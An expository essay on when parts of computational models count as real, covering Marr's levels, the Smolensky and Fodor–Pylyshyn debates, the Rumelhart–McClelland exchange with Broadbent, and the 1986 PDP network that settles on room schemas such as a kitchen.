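# When the Parts of a Computational Model Are Real: Levels of Explanation in Minds and Neural Networks

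## What it means to call part of a model real

In cognitive psychology, a schema is a structure of general knowledge, such as what kitchens contain, that fills in what the input leaves out. Someone who hears that a room has an oven will usually assume it also has a sink and a refrigerator. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) describes a small computer model that does much the same. It uses parallel distributed processing (PDP), or computation by many simple elements working at once. When the researchers switched on the elements for "oven" and "ceiling", the model added a sink, a refrigerator, a toaster and most of the rest of an ordinary kitchen. None of its elements stands for "kitchen", which raises the question of whether the model contains a kitchen schema.

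This is a small case of a general problem about computational models. A model can reproduce a behaviour even if nothing inside it matches the parts a psychologist would use to explain that behaviour. It can also contain such a part in a form that is hard to recognise. Philosophers and psychologists argued about this problem in the 1980s, and it now faces researchers who study the insides of language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text.

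### Units, weights and patterns

The 1986 model belongs to connectionism, which explains thinking in terms of networks of simple units. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and affects other units through connections, each of which has a strength called its weight. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defines the influence of one unit on another as the sender's activation times the weight of the connection. A unit with a positive activation therefore pushes its neighbour's activation up through a positive weight and down through a negative one.

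A network of four units can show how this works and where it becomes difficult. Two units are inputs, one for "oven" and one for "bed", each set to 1 if a room has the thing and 0 if it does not. An output unit should come on for a room with exactly one of the two (an ordinary kitchen or bedroom) and stay off for a room with neither (an empty room) or both (a studio flat). The fourth unit, between the inputs and the output, is called a hidden unit. The hidden unit and the output unit each add up the influences that reach them, and take the value 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not.

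The network could not do this with only its inputs and output. The output must stay off for the empty room, so its threshold cannot be below zero. Each input's weight must exceed the threshold by itself. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so the output wrongly comes on for the studio flat.

The hidden unit allows more than one solution. In one, the BOTH network, each input has a weight of 1 to the hidden unit, whose threshold is 1.5, so the hidden unit comes on only when oven and bed are both present. Each input also has a weight of 1 to the output, the hidden unit has a weight of −2 to the output, and the output's threshold is 0.5. In another, the ANY network, the hidden unit's threshold is instead 0.5, so either input turns it on. The hidden unit has a weight of 3 to the output, each input has a weight of −2 to the output, and the output's threshold is again 0.5.

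| Room | Oven | Bed | Hidden unit, BOTH network | Hidden unit, ANY network | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Studio flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so their outputs alone can't distinguish them, but they work differently inside. If an experimenter presents the studio flat and holds the hidden unit at 0, the BOTH network's output flips from 0 to 1, because the two inputs add up to 2 and nothing cancels them. The ANY network's output stays at 0, since its inputs add up to −4.

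Here the weights were given in advance, but connectionist networks usually learn theirs from sample pairs of inputs and outputs. As Smolensky notes, the training does not prescribe values for the hidden units. People therefore have to find out afterwards what a hidden unit does, and current networks can have trillions of connections.

Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, contrasts localist representations, in which a unit codes for only one thing, with distributed ones, in which each unit helps represent several things. In a distributed representation, the content belongs to a pattern over many units. Suppose four units represent a kitchen by the activations 1, 1, 1, 0, a bathroom by 0, 1, 1, 1 and a bedroom by 1, 0, 0, 1. A further unit whose incoming weights match the kitchen pattern receives a total of 3 from the kitchen, 2 from the bathroom and 1 from the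 bedroom. Similar patterns have similar effects, without any separate rule. Every unit that is on for the kitchen is also on for some other room, so someone who searched these units one at a time would find none that meant "kitchen", but would be wrong to conclude that the network had no way of representing one.

### Marr's three levels

Whether a system has a certain part can also depend on the level of description, the vocabulary of states and operations in which one states and predicts its behaviour. The best-known division into levels comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), a book on how brains and machines see. Marr illustrated it with a cash register, and McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, goes through the example:

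- At the computational level the question is what the device does and why. A cash register does arithmetic, so the theory at this level is the theory of addition.
- At the algorithmic level the question is how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and by what steps it gets from one to the other. It might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9.
- At the implementational level the question is what physically does this. The digits might be positions of a ten-notch metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit.

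Whether the register has a carry digit is a fact about that particular machine at the algorithmic level. The theory of addition does not include a carry digit, and a machine that looked up every sum in a table would satisfy the theory without ever carrying. Very different machines can still use the same algorithm. Marr pointed out that a child who adds on paper may follow the same one as the register, though the two have nothing physical in common.

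McClamrock objects that Marr's three-level scheme conflates two kinds of change. Going down a level can mean breaking a part into smaller parts, or it can mean describing only the part's local properties and leaving out its role in the larger system. The same processor instruction, which stores a number at some address, may set a carry digit at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. The instruction is the same size in both places, but its role differs. McClamrock also sees no reason why a system should have exactly three levels. An ordinary computer runs programs inside other programs, several deep, and the number of levels in a brain has to be discovered. McClamrock would keep Marr's three levels as three kinds of question that one can ask at each level a system turns out to have: how a structure works, what it contributes to the whole, and what its simplest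 operations consist of. This seems the better reading for neural networks too, because nobody knows in advance how many levels they have.

It is easy to move from one level to another without noticing. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that formal logic can describe the problem a reasoner has to solve, or can be a hypothesis about the steps the reasoner goes through. People who see behaviour that fits the logic are tempted to assume that the reasoner goes through those steps. In the kitchen example, the model plainly fills in what kitchens usually contain. The further claim that it does this by looking up a stored description of kitchens is about the algorithm and needs its own evidence.

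### The network itself and the mind it models

People can study a network in its own right or use it as a model of something else, and those who ask whether one of its parts is real do not always make clear which they mean.

Researchers often study language models for their own sake. An induction head, for example, is a component that forms during training and specialises in copying material from the input to the output. Griffiths and colleagues count it among the reproducible findings about these networks. A researcher can establish what an induction head does without taking a view on whether human readers have one.

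The other question is about people, and the network is a hypothesis about them. Young children who have reliably said "went" often start to say "goed" or "wented". The traditional explanation is that they have learned a rule, "add -ed", which overrides the older form. Smolensky describes a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that accounts for the same sequence with no rule in it. As the vocabulary fills up with regular verbs, the weights that used to produce "went" are no longer strong enough against the many that push towards "-ed". So a system can show the pattern without the rule, but we can't tell from the network alone whether children have the rule.

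Griffiths and colleagues ask how far a match in behaviour requires a match in mechanism, and leave the question open. The BOTH and ANY networks show that systems can match in behaviour without matching in mechanism at all when the behaviour consists of only four answers. A match across a wider range of behaviour should make a match in mechanism more likely, and Griffiths and colleagues want comparisons to cover patterns of error, reaction times and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy.

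Three terms help keep the claims separate. A part is functionally real if the system's behaviour depends on it in the way its description implies, as interventions can show. The hidden unit of the BOTH network is functionally real under the description "oven and bed are both present". A part is psychologically real if it is functionally real and also plays the role of a state or process in a true psychological explanation. Anyone who claims this has to say whose psychology they mean, the network's (if it has one) or that of the people it models. A state is near-psychological if it carries content and affects behaviour but lacks some characteristic of a full psychological state, such as a belief or desire.

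The notion of functional reality is fairly uncontroversial, even where it is hard to establish. The two psychological terms are disputed because there is no agreed list of the features a state must have to qualify. Smolensky believed that networks embody principles of cognition, but he conceded in 1988 that those under study lacked anything "that could justly be called an intentional psychology", meaning a psychology of states such as belief and desire. Psychological plausibility is a weaker notion and more common in the modelling literature. Varma considers a mechanism plausible if it fits what is known about neural processing and can be defined without other cognitive terms. Units and weights do well on the second criterion because they can be defined with a little mathematics. Meeting these criteria is reason to think that a mechanism could be part of a mind, but many such mechanisms are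 not.

### Real, approximate or a manner of speaking

Two people can agree about every unit and weight in a network and still disagree about whether it has a schema. A realist says it does, because some part of the network, however spread out, does what schemas do. A more cautious observer may call the schema a useful approximation that is correct under most conditions, and use the units and weights to explain where it goes wrong. A sceptic will treat the schema as only a manner of speaking, like saying the sun goes down, and hold that no explanation needs it once the true account is available.

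In his reply to critics, Smolensky distinguished three ways that a lower-level description of a system can relate to a higher-level one. If the lower level implements the higher, as a computer's circuits implement its program, the higher-level description is complete and precise, and the states it picks out change exactly according to its laws. If the two levels have no systematic relation, the higher-level description does not help explain the system and science can drop it. Smolensky placed the relation between connectionist networks and symbolic theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of word-like symbols, between these extremes. He compared this to the relation between quantum theory and Newtonian mechanics, which is very nearly right about large bodies for reasons that quantum theory explains.

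Readers had trouble understanding this middle position. In commentaries published with Smolensky's article, one researcher took it to define the "eliminative stance" and another called it a "strong implementational" view. Rumelhart and colleagues invite a similar misreading when they write that "Schemata are not things". They mean that the network stores only weights, not a schema as a separate object. They still treat descriptions in terms of schemata as approximations, which are more accurate the more tightly the units in a group are coupled.

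McClamrock uses an adding machine that makes errors with large numbers to illustrate the question of how close an approximation has to be. "Adder" is a good description of the machine if the errors begin only at astronomically large numbers, but probably not if they begin anywhere above 7. McClamrock doubts that there is a general rule for the cases in between.

The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argued in their commentary on Smolensky that an approximate description may still describe something real. A person enters into a contract by signing their name, and the contract is as real as the signature. Similarly, a brain might manipulate symbols imperfectly by means of finer-grained processes, and the symbol manipulation would still be real. Robert Van Gulick, another commentator, observed that the regularities of a gas may be less exact than those of its molecules and still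 be the ones that explain what we want to know, especially when they hold across many different arrangements of molecules.

These replies seem right. If inexactness were enough to make a part unreal, little outside fundamental physics would count as real. But as Smolensky's position makes explicit, realists still have to work out where the higher-level description holds, where it breaks down and why. Otherwise "approximately a kitchen schema" could describe any network that sometimes guesses right about kitchens. This work remains to be done for current systems. Griffiths and colleagues set out the same range of possibilities for today's networks, from implementing symbolic systems to making symbols unnecessary, and expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

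Choosing among these attitudes takes a series of checks, done in order. The first is to settle the level of description, because a carry digit that is absent at one level may be visible at another. The second is to identify the part, which for a schema may be a pattern across many units. An experimenter can then alter the part and see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. If it does, the experimenter still has to connect the two levels in both directions, from the units to the schema and from the schema to the units. The next check is to rule out rival translations, because even a good connection proves little if an equally good one would turn the same units into a different schema. Whether the part is psychological or merely close to it, and whether people have anything like it, are questions worth asking only after these checks.

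## Stating which level the claim is about

Suppose one psychologist claims that people have a separate detector in memory for each word they know, and another claims that memory for words lies in connections that all the words share. They may disagree, or they may both be right if the detectors are made of the shared connections. No experiment can settle the matter until each psychologist says which level the claim is about and how that level relates to the other.

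Psychologists had a similar argument in 1985, in a single issue of a journal. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model in which no memory is stored in a separate place. Each experience slightly changes many weights, which also store traces of other experiences. In a comment, Donald Broadbent agreed that memory was probably distributed, but argued that this was a fact about implementation, on which psychological evidence had no bearing. In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied that their model was a psychological theory and competed with other psychological theories.

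### Word detectors and half a logogen

Rumelhart and McClelland report that Broadbent used only two of Marr's levels, the computational and the implementational, and placed psychology at the computational one. They replied that he had left out the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems people find hard and how noise impairs performance. None of this is relevant to a purely computational theory, which specifies only what function the system computes.

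Broadbent also argued that a system with a separate place for each memory can compute anything that a distributed system can. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this kind of equivalence was too weak to be useful, and gave the example of sorting. One way to sort a list is to take each item in turn and compare it with those already in order until you find its place. For 1,000 names this can take 499,500 comparisons. Another way is to split the list in half, sort each half by the same method and merge the results, which takes fewer than 9,000. If the list doubles in length, the work roughly quadruples with the first method and slightly more than doubles with the second. Both methods produce the same sorted list, but someone could tell them apart by timing them on two lists of different lengths.

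The levels also constrain one another. An algorithm that had to store more separate events than the brain has synapses would be a poor theory of human memory, however well it fitted the behaviour. So would one that needed more than about one sequential step per millisecond.

One competitor they had in mind was John Morton's 1969 logogen model. A logogen detects a single word. It collects evidence from sight, sound and context, and when the evidence passes a threshold, the word becomes available as a response. The threshold then drops for a time, which explains why people recognise a word more easily if they have met it recently. But experiments showed that this benefit depended on the form in which the word came back. If seeing a word does little to help someone recognise it by ear, perhaps each word has one logogen for sight and another for sound. Effects of format, such as print or handwriting,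 would require still more logogens.

A distributed model does not require anyone to count logogens. In a made-up example, the printed word "bread" turns on units 1 to 4 of a network, and the handwritten word turns on units 3 to 6. Each unit that was recently on saves 5 milliseconds when it turns on again. Print followed by print then saves 20 milliseconds, and handwriting followed by print saves 10, because the two patterns share two units. A single logogen for both formats would save 20 milliseconds in either case, while separate logogens would save 20 in the first case and nothing in the second. The network behaves as if the two formats shared half a logogen. Rumelhart and McClelland saw no difficulty in this, because a logogen in their model is only something that may emerge from the interactions of many parts and need not be discrete.

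Broadbent answered the problem of too many logogens by suggesting that the benefit of repetition might arise along the whole route a stimulus takes through the system, with only some of it in the logogen. In the made-up case, a shared logogen could account for 10 milliseconds of the benefit, and the earlier processing of printed letters could account for the rest. So a saving of 10 milliseconds would not refute the logogen model, but it would count somewhat in favour of the distributed model, which produces graded effects without an extra assumption. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that the two kinds of model would be hard to tell apart by experiment, especially if the model with separate places stored both individual examples and typical cases.

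However, they denied that this made one model an implementation of the other. Two theories with different assumptions can happen to make the same predictions about a set of data. For example, the BOTH and ANY networks agree on all four rooms, but neither implements the other.

### Two analogies for how levels relate

Rumelhart and McClelland thought Broadbent was partly right. Their model was at a lower level than the logogen model, although both were algorithmic. It was still an open question how a description of whole detectors relates to a description of the connections underneath, and they considered two analogies for that relation.

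Many of their colleagues favoured a comparison with programming. A compiler translates Pascal, a programming language that people can read fairly easily, into assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. On this analogy, the logogen model is the Pascal version of a theory and the network is the assembly version, and there seems little reason to use assembly code when one could say the same thing more briefly in Pascal.

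The reply was that the two versions are sure to match exactly only when someone wrote the program in Pascal first and then compiled it. Most possible assembly programs are not the output of any Pascal compiler. For instance, an assembly programmer can make a program overwrite one of its own instructions as it runs, which standard Pascal cannot express. A Pascal programmer could simulate the whole machine, but the variables in the simulation would stand for memory cells, not for whatever the original program was about. Since the brain was not compiled from a psychological theory, there is no reason to assume that an exact higher-level description of it exists.

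This argument is sound, but it only removes a reason to expect an exact match. It doesn't show that there isn't one. Someone who writes assembly code by hand may have a familiar sorting method in mind and carry it out perfectly. Learning or evolution might likewise produce a mechanism that follows a simple procedure exactly, if the task rewards exactness. The argument does imply that anyone who calls a network an implementation has to demonstrate the match.

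They preferred the analogy with Newtonian and quantum mechanics, which Smolensky had suggested to them. Newtonian mechanics treats a ball as a single object and ignores most of its internal structure, which makes the calculations much simpler. Physicists know in which situations it fails. A rough test is to compare an object's quantum wavelength with the size of whatever it interacts with. For a thrown baseball, the wavelength is about 10⁻³⁴ metres, far too small to matter. For an electron moving at a million metres per second, it is several times the width of an atom, so Newtonian mechanics does not work for electrons in atoms.

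If logogens are approximations in the way that Newtonian objects are, a more exact theory should let us calculate in advance when the logogen model will fail, and by how much. Nobody could do that in 1985, so anyone who made the comparison then was promising a theory that did not yet exist.

Smolensky could come closer to the standard with a small model of an electrical circuit. The model answers questions such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. Some of its units represent whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. The connections push the network towards allowed combinations, but each push is a soft constraint that others can outweigh. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, which is the same answer it would give if Ohm's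 law (voltage equals current times resistance) were written into it.

Outside those conditions, the description breaks down in a predictable way. If someone specifies that the current and the resistance both rose while the voltage fell, no state of the network can satisfy Ohm's law. In strict logic, any conclusion follows from such a contradiction, but the network settles on a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Its answers also get gradually worse as it is given less time. Smolensky and a colleague built the knowledge of circuits in by hand, so the model proves only that a network can relate to a set of rules in this way. Researchers would have to check case by case whether a network that has learned its own weights does the same.

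### Three levels, and two kinds of thinking

The circuit model can be described in terms of voltages and laws or in terms of units and weights. Smolensky called the first description the conceptual level because it uses the concepts that people consciously use in thinking about the task. He called the level of units and weights subconceptual and put the neural level below it.

A claim about a unit in a connectionist model is therefore not a claim about a neuron. Units resemble neurons more than symbols in how they process information. But unlike neurons, they have no position in space, and they pass on a continuous quantity rather than sending discrete pulses to distant cells. Modelers have usually based what units represent on existing theories of the task, because so little was known about how the brain represents things like language.

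To show how well each level describes each kind of system, Smolensky imagined the same mental process in a brain, in a connectionist computer that models the brain, and in a conventional computer that runs a symbolic program.

| System | Level of description | How well the description holds |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Neural | Exactly |
| Brain | Subconceptual | To a good approximation |
| Connectionist computer | Subconceptual | Exactly |
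| Connectionist computer | Conceptual, for conscious rule-following | To a good approximation |
| Connectionist computer | Conceptual, for intuition | Roughly |
| Conventional computer | Conceptual, for either | Exactly |

The entries are hypotheses, and Smolensky allowed that the subconceptual description of the brain might prove to be only rough. They still help with prediction, because anyone predicting a system's behaviour can ignore everything below the highest level that is exact. We can predict the symbolic program's behaviour without considering the circuits, but to predict the connectionist computer's behaviour exactly, we have to go down to the units.

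The table gives conscious rule-following and intuition separate entries because Smolensky thought they worked differently in the same network. He used "intuition" to mean nearly all skilled performance, including perception, fluent speech and practised movement. Conscious rules are different because people made them to share with others. Everyone has access to a rule stated in words and can check whether someone has followed it, and a beginner can use it without experience of the task.

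Suppose a learner of German has memorised the rule that the verb goes at the end of a subordinate clause. In a network, the whole rule could be a stored pattern of activity. When the learner begins a subordinate clause, the part of the pattern that represents the condition becomes active and brings back the rest, including the instruction. The pattern must then stay stable while the learner acts on it, and a beginner can manage only one memorised rule at a time. A conceptual description, in which the learner retrieves a rule and then applies it, fits this process well but not perfectly, because which rule comes to mind depends on association, which can go wrong.

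Each use of the rule also adjusts the weights that lead directly from the situation to the response. With enough practice, the speaker responds before having time to recall the rule. No stable pattern then corresponds to the rule, and the weights that produce the response satisfy many other constraints in parallel. A grammar book may still describe what the fluent speaker says, but it now describes the process only roughly. So "the speaker uses the verb-final rule" could be nearly right about someone in the first month of study and badly wrong about the same person ten years later.

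This also matters for the programming analogy, because a conscious rule exists before the behaviour and the person sets out to carry it out. That gives a reason to expect a close match between the levels, which is missing for intuition. Smolensky conceded that nobody in 1988 could build a network that interpreted instructions in this way. Networks that follow written instructions are now common, but that alone doesn't show that they do it by retrieving and applying a stored rule.

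### The charge of mere implementation

The most influential challenge to this picture came from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended symbolic theories. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued that anyone making a claim about the architecture of the mind must first specify which level they mean. It counted a level as cognitive if the system's states at that level represent something in the world. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that finding that neurons form a connectionist network would not by itself reveal anything about the architecture of thought, because such a network can run a symbolic program. Rumelhart had hoped to find a single underlying process that produces both rule-like behaviour and its exceptions. They replied that such a process must exist at some level, since quantum mechanics underlies both.

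Fodor and Pylyshyn held that mental representations have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. A symbolic machine that infers A from "A and B" works on an expression that literally contains "A", and it can use the same operation to infer C from "C and D". In the networks they described, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The second node is not part of the first, even though its label is part of the first node's label, and changing the labels would not change how the network runs. They thought this was a fatal flaw because human abilities are linked. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

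*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sums up the result as a dilemma. If networks only associate representations that have no structure, they can't explain much of cognition. If their processes do involve structured representations, they merely implement a symbolic theory and add nothing at the cognitive level.

Smolensky agreed that mere implementation would be a defeat for the research he was describing, but he thought this outcome unlikely because he expected no symbolic program to describe intuition exactly. He also did not think it mattered that networks and conventional computers can simulate each other. When a conventional computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights, not for voltages or for concepts such as "verb", so the simulation does not support a theory at the conceptual level.

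He answered the demand for structure with an example that Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate. If we subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee, the remainder ought to represent coffee. It does include features such as hot liquid and a burnt smell, but it also includes brown liquid in contact with porcelain, which would be missing if we had started with a can of coffee. The part of the representation that stands for coffee therefore varies with its surroundings, whereas the symbol "coffee" is the same in every expression. The different coffee patterns still overlap enough to have similar effects, so they function nearly as identical symbols do in a symbolic system.

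In a commentary on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued against this middle ground. They said that if the parts help to explain what the network does, then the network implements a symbolic process, and if they don't, the appearance of parts is an accident. This seems to overlook the possibility that the coffee patterns could explain most of what a network does in most contexts but fail to in others, where one would have to look at the individual units. Smolensky made up his example for illustration, so it isn't evidence about whether any particular network is like this.

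Van Gulick pointed out in his commentary that Smolensky's paradigms contradict each other only because each is supposed to describe the level at which a complete and exact description is possible. He doubted that the brain has such a level. If the descriptions don't have to be exact, a network that roughly matches the brain could also implement a symbolic theory that roughly matches the brain.

The charge is also ambiguous about what the network is supposed to implement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing some system of sentence-like representations from implementing a particular one that psychologists already had in mind. A network could do the first without the second, and would then teach psychologists something new about cognition. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, add that connectionists had made many attempts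 to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

### Whether the symbols survive

Even if Smolensky was right about intuition, that would not settle whether mental symbols exist. Stich compares two episodes from the history of science in *From connectionism to eliminativism*. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and their theory made increasingly accurate predictions. When a better theory, about the motion of molecules, replaced it, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Copernicus also overturned an earlier theory, but nobody concluded that the planets did not exist, only that Ptolemy had been wrong about their motions.

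There is no accepted rule for telling these outcomes apart. Stich proposed checking whether anything in the new theory could be the thing the old theory described. A symbolic system can add or move one symbol without disturbing the rest, so when a person learns what an echidna is, a symbolic model adds a symbol for echidnas. When a network learns this, weights change throughout the network, and Stich expected that no identifiable group of units would come to refer to echidnas. He concluded that symbols are like caloric wherever connectionist models turn out to be better, though he called this a judgement call.

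His test is better than asking whether the old theory was exact, which Ptolemy's was not. But his answer depends on a prediction about what researchers will find inside networks. Even if changes in weights are widespread, a network could have a stable pattern of activity for echidnas, just as four shared units could represent a kitchen. If such a pattern exists and has the right effects, "the concept of an echidna" refers to something, even if it is less discrete than a symbol.

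### Finding where the predictions diverge

McClamrock thought the 1985 exchange had become a dispute over a label. In his account, Broadbent claimed the algorithmic level for the standard theories, and Rumelhart and McClelland claimed it for their own. In their reply, though, they say Broadbent claimed the computational level. If Marr's levels are kinds of question that arise at every layer of organization, we don't have to choose between the two claims to the algorithmic level. A description of a network could explain the basic steps of a higher-level algorithm, and both descriptions would be algorithmic.

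This doesn't mean that every description is acceptable. A higher-level theory may be too far from what the system actually does. A lower-level one may miss an important generalisation or bury it in detail. The relation between two descriptions still has to be one thing or another, and the way to discover it is to look for conditions under which they lead to different predictions:

1. State both descriptions in enough detail to predict more than final answers. Times, errors and the effects of damage or of changing an internal state are often more informative.
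2. Say which states at the lower level count as which states at the higher one. If nobody can do this, even perfect agreement shows only that two theories fit the same data.
3. Test unusual conditions, such as contradictory information, time pressure and unfamiliar formats. Ordinary conditions are where an approximation is most likely to pass for an implementation.
4. Where the predictions differ, find out which is correct, and whether the lower-level theory can explain why the other one works elsewhere.

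If the states correspond step by step and tests find no difference, the lower level probably implements the higher, though a later test could still reveal one. If differences appear only where the lower-level theory predicts them, the higher-level description is an approximation. If the two differ and neither can account for the other's successes, they are rivals, and we have to choose between them on the evidence. But as Woodfield and Morton noted in their commentary on Smolensky, a brain might run a symbolic process in one part and a connectionist process in another, as a person can play the piano with one hand and stir coffee with the other. So before calling two theories rivals, one should check that they are about the same process.

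The test would measure how much seeing a handwritten word, such as "bread", speeds up recognition of the same word in print, across many words and styles of writing. If the speed-up was always either complete or absent, and the patterns of activity fell into equally distinct groups, that would suggest that the network implements logogens. If the speed-up was all-or-nothing for ordinary writing but graded for unusual scripts, in proportion to the overlap between patterns, logogens would be a good approximation with a known limit. If it was graded everywhere, that would favour the distributed model as a rival to logogens, and there would be no answer to how many logogens a word has. The test works only if the defender of logogens says beforehand how much of the speed-up comes from earlier stages of processing, because otherwise Broadbent's amendment could explain any result.

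## Deciding what counts as a part: schemas in a network of rooms

People who agree on a level of description can still look for the wrong kind of part. The network of rooms that Rumelhart and colleagues built in 1986 has a kitchen schema, but no single unit that comes on for kitchens. The researchers proposed that schemas are properties of whole networks. They had considered the idea that a schema is a unit, and saw some merit in it because a unit registers how well its input fits. But a unit has no internal structure and no default values, which are the things a schema assumes when nobody has said otherwise.

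Earlier theorists had usually treated a schema as a stored data structure. Marvin Minsky's frames and the scripts of Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had slots to fill, with a default for each. According to Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony objected that understanding an everyday event takes several scripts at once. They also thought the defaults should depend on one another, so that learning a bedroom is large would change what furniture one expects in it. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, nobody had built that into a working model.

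### Forty descriptors and a formula

The researchers chose 40 descriptors of rooms, including "ceiling", "oven", "sofa", "telephone" and five sizes from "very small" to "very large". They asked two people to imagine an office and say whether each descriptor was true of it, then do the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom. After several rounds they had 16 descriptions of each kind of room, or 80 in all. The network has one unit for each descriptor and none for the names of the five kinds of room.

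The weight between two units depends on how often their descriptors went together:

weight = ln [(both present × both absent) ÷ (only the first present × only the second present)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each term is the proportion of rooms of that sort. Suppose, to use made-up counts, that "oven" and "refrigerator" are both present in 15 rooms and both absent in 63, and that each appears without the other in 1. Each proportion is a count divided by 80, and the 80s cancel, so we can use the counts directly. The weight is ln (15 × 63 ÷ 1), or ln 945, which is about 6.9, so each unit strongly activates the other. If all four combinations were equally common, the weight would be ln 1, or zero, because one descriptor would give no information about the other.

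If two descriptors never appeared together, the formula would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The researchers avoided this by assuming that everything has some very small probability, 0.00001. If "bed" and "oven" each appeared in 16 rooms but never in the same one, the weight between them would then be about −8.8.

Each unit also has a bias, a constant input that reflects how common its descriptor is. For a descriptor that is true of 16 rooms and false of 64, the bias is ln(16 ÷ 64), or about −1.4, so the unit tends to stay off unless other units turn it on.

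### Settling on a kitchen

To run the network, the researchers clamped one or more units, fixing their activations at 1. The program then picked one of the other units at random and added up its bias and the influences on it. If this total, called the net input, was positive, the unit's activation moved towards 1, and if it was negative, towards 0. The program repeated this step until the activations stopped changing.

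Although each unit responds only to its own net input, the network as a whole moves in a definite direction. The researchers defined the goodness of a state, G, which measures how well the state fits the weights and biases:

G = Σ (weight × activation of one unit × activation of the other) + Σ (bias × activation)

The first sum covers every pair of units, and the second covers every unit. A graded external input would add another term of the same form as the bias. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a later guide to running such models, explains why G keeps rising. The terms in G that involve a given unit add up to its activation times its net input. So raising the activation when the net input is positive, or lowering it when the net input is negative, can only increase G. The argument requires the weight between two units to be the same in both directions and the units to change one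 at a time. If two units with a strong negative weight between them both turned on at once, G could fall.

We can picture each state as a point on a map and its goodness as the height of the land there. The network climbs until every small step would take it downhill. The peak where it stops is a stable state, though not necessarily the highest peak. With 40 units that are each on or off, the map has 2⁴⁰ points, or about 1.1 trillion.

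In one run, the researchers clamped "oven" and "ceiling", which indicated only that the subject was a room. The unit for "coffee cup" came on weakly, followed by "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", and then "toaster" and "coffeepot". The network stopped with 15 units on. The other seven were "walls", "window", "drapes", "telephone", "clock", "stove" and "cupboard". When the researchers started from "desk", "bathtub", "sofa" or "bed" instead, the network settled on a typical office, bathroom, living room or bedroom. Whenever they clamped exactly one descriptor, it ended in one of these five states.

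The clamped unit determines which peaks are uphill from the starting state. With "bed" on, there is a dip in goodness before the kitchen peak, and with "oven" on, there is one before the bedroom peak. The network can't cross these dips because it only climbs. Goodness stays high between the office and bedroom peaks, but it falls below zero between the kitchen, the bathroom and the bedroom. A mixture of those three rooms therefore fits the weights worse than a state with every unit off, which has a goodness of zero.

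Stability alone doesn't make a state a schema, though. The same chapter describes a network of 16 units for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people see as facing one way or the other. Eight units stand for one way of seeing the corners and eight for the other. The network has 65,536 possible on-off states, but it nearly always reaches one of the two that match what people see. When its input is strong, however, it occasionally settles into another stable state, an impossible cube with two front faces. To call the state reached from "oven" a kitchen schema, one therefore has to show that it also does what psychologists wanted schemas to do.

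### Defaults, smaller schemas and a fancy bedroom

Psychologists wanted schemas to supply defaults, and the network does this for size. The five size units have negative weights to one another, so normally only one stays on, and together they act as a slot. The unit that stays on is "very small" in the typical bathroom, "small" in the kitchen, "medium" in the bedroom, "large" in the office and "very large" in the living room. Each value results from the input from the other units and is not stored as a default.

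Schemas are also supposed to contain smaller ones. In the room data, windows and drapes almost always go together. The typical office has neither, and when the researchers plotted the goodness of the office with different amounts of each, it was high when both were on or both were off, and low when only one was on. To use made-up numbers, suppose the weight between the two units is 6, and the bias and the rest of the office together push each of them down by 3.1. Adding either one alone lowers the goodness by 3.1. Adding both changes it by 6 − 3.1 − 3.1 = −0.2, so the office, left to itself, stays as it is. But if someone clamps "window" on, the net input to "drapes" becomes 6 − 3.1 = 2.9, and "drapes" turns on too. The pair behaves like one small part that can join several kinds of room. An easy chair and a floor lamp form another such part, as do a desk and its chair.

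In the most informative run, the researchers clamped both "bed" and "sofa". Each had led to a different room when it was the only clue. Together they produced what the researchers called a large, fancy bedroom, with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. Neither a bedroom nor a living room is large by default. The size in turn affected the contents, since a bedroom set to "large" acquires a fireplace. This is the dependence among defaults that Rumelhart and Ortony had wanted. A program that stored five room descriptions and returned the closest would have produced an ordinary bedroom or living room.

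The clamps held the bed and the sofa in place during this run, so the network might not stay in the fancy bedroom state without the clamps. It seems better to think of the fancy bedroom as an ad hoc combination of parts that also occur elsewhere.

### What exists when the network is idle

This leaves more than one candidate for the kitchen schema. The settled state is easy to identify, but it disappears when the run ends. The weights remain, but no set of them is reserved for kitchens, since "window" and "telephone" also belong to other rooms. Rumelhart and colleagues chose something in between, writing that a schema corresponds most closely to a coalition, a group of units that tend to turn one another on and to turn the same other units off. A settled state is a configuration of several coalitions.

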